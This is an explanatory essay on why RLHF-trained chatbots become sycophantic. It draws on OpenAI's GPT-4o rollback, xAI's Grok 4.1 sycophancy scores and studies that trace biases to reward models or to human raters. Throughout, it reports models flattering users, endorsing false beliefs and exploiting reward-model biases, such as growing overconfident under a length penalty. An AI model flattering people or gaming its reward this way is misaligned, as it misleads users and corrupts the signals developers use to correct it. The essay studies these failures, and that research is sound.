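After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. The volunteers would be users too, so their specific objections may be more useful than their average rating.

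By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had made one real change. It was using live traffic to count how often the model flattered people, which it could do even if they enjoyed it. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's system card, which gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of prompts. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

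Later tests use knowledge from outside the user population. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update and created new evaluations. However, language models grade the replies, and they have blind spots of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) reports that the company ran the mental health tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way.

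Some users still disliked GPT-5, the safer version, complaining that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Elon Musk's company xAI published both kinds of measurement when it launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It had tested preliminary versions on live traffic for two weeks, and xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to the previous one in 64.78% of blind comparisons. Voters on Arena, the public ranking, agreed, putting the new model's two versions first and second, while Grok 4 had been 33rd.

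xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives the results of a sycophancy test developed at Anthropic, in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 gave sycophantic answers 7% of the time, and the new versions did so 19% and 23% of the time, even though xAI had trained them to be less sycophantic. The users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for good reasons, such as better writing, since the test and the comparisons used different conversations. But two panels of users had approved a model that was about three times as likely to go along with a user's mistake. In this case the developer had run the test that OpenAI lacked in April, and it released the model anyway.

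## When the evidence cannot say whether the reward model or the people were wrong

xAI's tests showed that Grok 4.1 went along with users' mistakes more often than its predecessor, but not why. The reward model may have overestimated how much people like agreement, or it may have predicted their liking correctly. Attribution means deciding whether a learned bad behavior exploited reward-model error, human misjudgment or both. Sometimes the available signals settle the question, and sometimes two answers fit them equally well.

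### What each pattern of signals supports

A developer can compare the reward model's score for an output with a new panel's verdict and with an independent signal, such as a test result or a search for a quotation.

| Reward-model score | Fresh panel | Independent signal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Rejects | Wrong | Reward-model error |
| High | Approves | Wrong | Human misjudgment, which the reward model predicted |
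| Well above the panel's rating | Approves weakly | Wrong | Both |
| High | Rejects | Correct | Both: the reward model mispredicted the raters, and the raters were wrong |
| High | Rejects | None | Reward-model error, but **open** whether the raters are right |
| High | Approves | None | **Open**: a correct output or a shared blind spot |
| High | Approves | Two signals disagree | **Open** until someone finds out which signal is mistaken |

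In mixed cases, the reward model and the people are both wrong, to varying degrees. Suppose the open-access answer deserves a 2 out of 10, the panel gives it a 6, and the reward model's score corresponds to a 9. Of the 7 excess points, 3 are reward-model error and 4 are human misjudgment. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues was also a mixed case.

When two independent signals disagree, the developer has to examine both. If an expert rejects a program that passed all its tests, finding one input on which the program fails would prove the expert right. If two experienced counselors disagree about advice on a friendship, there may be no comparable evidence to look for.

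Even when a panel approves an output that is clearly wrong, the raters' mistake may not be why the trained system produced it. A reward model might score the open-access answer highly because it is long, while the panel approves it because of the statistics. Teaching raters to check quotations would then change the panel's verdict but not the score. To find the cause, the developer has to trace a particular feature of the replies from the ratings to the trained system.

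### How training enlarges a slight bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do this in theory for one feature, agreement with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, some of the starting model's replies endorse the belief and the rest correct it. Let p be the share that endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing replies, where r is the reward-model score and β is the weight on the penalty for drift, and let m₀ be the same average over the correcting replies. If training reaches the maximum of its objective, the share of endorsing replies becomes

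p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀),

which is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

A very small preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example of a systematic shift in ratings that moves the preference for one reply from 50% to 53%. If raters favored endorsing replies by that margin, a reward model that fitted them perfectly would score those replies 0.12 points higher. With β at 0.1, training would raise their share from 20% to 45%. A developer would need about 2,200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing 53% from an even split, so a panel of ordinary size would probably not detect the preference.

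Shapira and colleagues also work out which ratings give endorsing replies a higher average score. For each pair of an endorsing and a correcting reply, they take the log odds that raters prefer the endorsing one, then average over the pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, endorsing replies score higher when this average is positive and lower when it is negative. The replies that win more votes can therefore score lower. Suppose raters choose the endorsing reply 57% of the time in nine pairs and 2% of the time in a tenth. Endorsing replies win 51.5% of the votes, but the average log odds is −0.14, so the correcting replies score higher.

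The average score predicts the direction of change only when training is light. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0, while 90% of endorsing replies score −0.5 and the other 10% score 1. Light training, with β at 1, makes endorsement less common. Heavier training, with β at 0.2, multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 15, because the few high-scoring replies outweigh the rest. A developer who checked only a lightly trained version would expect the opposite of what heavier training produces.

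Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor replies that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user, and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made endorsement more common on the prompts where it had scored higher on average, and rarer on the others.

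These experiments support the step from scores to behavior, but they had no raters, so they do not show that people caused the bias in the scores. The researchers describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling. Their theory largely assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that fits them well, and under that assumption any bias in the scores must come from people's preferences.

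Shapira and colleagues suggest a way to learn more about how raters contribute to the error. A rater may favor a reply that endorses a user's false belief because it sounds supportive, or because the rater shares the belief. The second reason should be more common when people rate replies to their own prompts. The researchers therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic systems than ratings from other people, but they have not tested this.

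### Which biases could have come from people

Some biases in real reward models could easily have come from people, and others probably did not. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. This bias could have come from raters, since crowdworkers in an earlier experiment missed more errors in assertive replies.

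An older reward model favored long answers, a bias it could have learned from people. Several newer models penalized length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, so this opposite bias probably came from the curation rather than from raters.

All five reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower rewards to text that was typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Raters do not calculate how probable a text is under one model compared with others, but they may have preferred one model's replies for their content, and the reward model may have learned to recognize that model's style instead.

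Sycophancy in reward models probably comes partly from people's ratings and partly from the models themselves. Fein and colleagues tested each reward model only on questions it answered correctly without a hint, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time. Three of them had the same training pipeline but different underlying language models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. Differences in the ratings can hardly explain that spread, so the underlying models probably contributed, although each rate covers a slightly different set of questions. The ratings could still explain whatever sycophancy the three share.

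*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closer to tracing biases to their source because it compares reward models with their training data and with new human judgments. In 2,500 comparisons from the training data, a reply with lists was preferred to one without them 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then edited replies to add one feature at a time and asked new raters to choose. The reward models' preference for lists closely matched the raters', so the models had apparently learned a human preference. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which points to reward-model error.

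Reward models and people chose flattering replies at similar overall rates, yet the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. A developer who compared only the overall rates would have missed this disagreement and concluded that the models were copying people.

### What votes cannot determine

Suppose a developer has traced a system's long replies to raters who prefer them. The raters may have a bias toward length, or longer replies may be better. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that when all the raters share the preference, nobody can tell from the votes alone which explanation is right.

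In their model, rater k has a bias θₖ toward replies with some feature. If reply 1 has the feature and reply 2 does not, the rater prefers reply 1 with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ),

where r₁ and r₂ are the true qualities of the replies. Now add a constant c to the quality of every reply with the feature and subtract c from every rater's bias. All the probabilities stay the same. If two raters have biases of 1.5 and 0.5, their votes can reveal that the biases differ by 1. But biases of 1 and 0 would produce identical votes if the feature also made replies better by 0.5.

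Treating c as quality instead of bias multiplies the odds that the trained system's reply has the feature by exp(c/β), or about 148 when c is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Ferrara and colleagues therefore need an assumption that does not come from the votes. By default, their method keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting model, but a developer can choose another target. They call this a normative decision, meaning a decision about what ought to happen.

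One test of the method used replies that ended with a signature and simulated raters who favored certain names. Ordinary training on these ratings raised the probability of a favored kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96, and the new method removed 81–95% of that shift. The right target was obvious here because a name has no bearing on quality. With real raters, the method removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training had produced, without lowering judged quality. That is a reason to think much of the extra length was useless, provided the judge had no bias about length.

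### Mistake or preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about behavior of every kind. They describe a person with two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions, including all the person's errors. An observer sees only the behavior,

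π = p(R).

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) would produce that behavior from that reward function. A rater who approves the open-access answer may want true answers and have been fooled by invented statistics. The rater may instead want impressive answers and be good at recognizing them. More strangely, the rater may want the opposite of what we suppose but pursue it so badly that the result looks like ordinary human behavior. All these explanations can fit every verdict the rater gives, so collecting more verdicts would not show which one is right.

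Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that the principle fails here. The explanation that people want to do exactly what they do, and always succeed, adds almost nothing to a description of their behavior. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify each bias and its strength, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An explanation that reverses both what people want and how they plan is about as simple as the realistic one, because it only adds two minus signs.

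*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, compares it to a choice between two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist could use either theory, but an AI developer has to choose, because a system that gives the rater true answers will behave differently from one that gives impressive answers.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already described the problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even this developer would not know which of the person's actions were mistakes.

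Developers can still identify some mistakes despite these two arguments. Christiano notes that in narrow tasks, a simple account of how people err can be good enough. People who rate programs almost certainly want them to work, so a developer can safely assume this. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Such agreement is harder to find when people rate comfort, fairness or style.

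### Is approval itself the target?

A developer could avoid the problem by treating approval as the goal. If readers enjoy a story, no answer key can show that they were wrong to enjoy it, and a developer who overrules them may just be imposing a different taste. Economists make a related assumption, called revealed preference, when they infer what people want from what they choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies a similar standard to reward models, under which the ideal model favors a feature about as often as people do, even if the feature is flattery.

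This view is less convincing when people would change their ratings after learning the facts, as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study did once they knew what they had bought. A chatbot trained on their first ratings would please them at first but leave them with a product they did not want.

A change of verdict is only more behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. Someone could insist that the shoppers' first rating expressed what they really wanted. To choose the second, we have to assume that a verdict based on more true information deserves more weight. This assumption is fairly safe, since most raters would probably accept it about their own verdicts.

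Trusting a changed verdict is less safe when raters have heard an argument than when they have learned a fact. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. They may have recognized a mistake or given in to a one-sided case. A developer who talks raters into a new verdict should also give other raters the best argument for the old one.

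Some people still prefer a model when they know its drawbacks. Some ChatGPT users, for example, missed its older, warmer models despite the publicity about flattery. If they understood that the praise meant little and enjoyed the conversations anyway, they were not mistaken about the praise, though they could still be wrong about how the conversations affected them. A developer may decide not to offer such a model, but raters' approval of it would not by itself be evidence that they had misjudged it.

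### Ratings without a settled preference

A rating may also reflect the lack of a settled view, rather than a preference or a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this happens often. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with AI systems, they found 44 cases in which one person rated an identical exchange more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

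The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers that people give only because someone asked. They classified another 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot. One rater, for instance, scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so these proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

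In a second dataset, where people judged how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. A larger panel would average out random ratings, but not a pattern like this. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also does not establish that the consistent raters were right.

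Repeating a question can reveal unstable verdicts, but not errors that raters share. A rater who always trusts precise statistics would approve the open-access answer today and again next month. Under the researchers' tests, this consistency would count as a sign of a genuine preference. Raters can also each be consistent while answering different questions, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive.

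### Repairs that look alike

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how a developer can go wrong by repairing the reward model to find out whether it or the raters caused a bad behavior. The developer might infer that the reward model was probably at fault if the behavior disappears, and suspect the raters if it continues.

They trained a small language model with a penalty for long replies. The heaviest penalty cut the average reply from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Phrases that express doubt make replies longer, and reward models tend to give them lower scores even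 without a length penalty.

The penalty had reduced one bias but given the system an incentive to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A repair can also remove something useful, as when a system leaves out necessary explanations to save words.

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a substitution and an overcorrection can all produce the same scores on such a set, even if the true quality of every reply in it is known. In their proof, they keep the set and the reward model the same and vary only the language model that the developer trains.

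For example, suppose one language model's short replies are no more confident than its long ones. A length penalty will make its replies shorter and change little else. If another model's short replies are mostly overconfident, the same penalty will make overconfidence common. A test on a fixed set of replies from other sources would give the same result for both models, because the set does not contain what either model will write after training.

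This happens with published repairs too. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method for removing length bias and found that, across all replies together, it reduced the average correlation strength between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. During training, however, a reward model has to choose between replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four leading reward models now favored shorter replies, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the repair. The researchers also reviewed 30 published papers on repairs, and none reported enough evidence to show that its repair had worked.

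A developer can provably distinguish the outcomes by comparing what the system writes after training with the repair and after training without it. The comparison must measure true quality, as well as every other unwanted feature. A new panel cannot measure true quality if its members also like confident replies. The guarantee covers only the features that the developer thought to measure.

### Following one feature from the ratings to the system

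A procedure for deciding whether the reward model or the people were wrong can combine these lessons. For example, the developer might obtain the following results for the feature that made the open-access answer persuasive, an invented statistic with a named source.

The developer first asks new raters from the same population to choose between two replies that differ only in whether they include an invented statistic, and repeats this with many such pairs. The raters choose the reply with the statistic 60% of the time, which rules out indifference to it. The developer should also look for the same preference in the original ratings, because raters may notice a feature more when someone has edited a reply to isolate it.

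The reward model then scores the same pairs. If it had copied the raters exactly, the statistic would add 0.41 points, the log odds for 60%. It adds 1 point instead. The raters' preference accounts for 0.41 of this, and the other 0.59 is reward-model error. An average lead of 0.41 would have suggested that the reward model matched the raters, but the developer would still have had to compare individual pairs, as the results for flattery showed.

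Next, the developer trains several versions of the system, changing only the reward for an invented statistic. Suppose 10% of the starting model's replies contain an invented statistic and β is 0.5. If training fully maximizes its objective, the results are as follows.

| What the statistic earns | Points | Replies with an invented statistic after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10% |
| The raters' preference only | 0.41 | 20% |
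| The reward model's excess only | 0.59 | 27% |
| Both | 1 | 45% |

Either cause alone would have increased the behavior, but together they increase it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The amount attributed to the raters therefore depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the reward model's excess first lowers the share from 45% to 20%, leaving 10 points for the raters' preference. Removing the raters' preference first lowers the share to 27%, which attributes 18 points to it. If the share had stayed at 45% when the statistic received no reward, some other feature would have been responsible. The developer also has to track length, confidence and agreement in every version, in case the changes have shifted the bias to one of them.

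Finally, the developer shows the raters the source passage, points out that the statistic is not in it, and asks them to choose again. If only 10% now choose the version with the statistic, most of those who changed their minds had misjudged it by their own standards. But people might reject any reply that comes with a warning. To check, the developer can attach false warnings to some real quotations. If raters look in the passage and keep those replies, they are judging the evidence, not just obeying the warning. Asking again a week later would show whether they stick with their new choice.

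If 60% still choose the reply with the invented statistic after checking the passage, ignorance no longer explains their choice. They may enjoy reading that reply more, or they may not care whether the figure is real. The developer can still call the statistic false, based on the passage, and refuse to produce it. But the developer would then be choosing not to satisfy a preference the raters hold.

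Some questions cannot be settled by checking a passage or waiting for an outcome. Suppose a user asks whether their late mother would have approved of selling the family home, and raters prefer a confident yes to an admission that the chatbot cannot know. The developer can still measure the raters' preference, how much the reward model exaggerates it, and how each affects the trained system. They can also remind raters that the chatbot never met the mother, and some will probably change their minds. Others may still choose the confident yes because they want comfort or believe it is true. The developer can correct the reward model's exaggeration, but whether to offer the reassurance that raters still prefer depends on what the developer thinks a grieving person should get from a chatbot.
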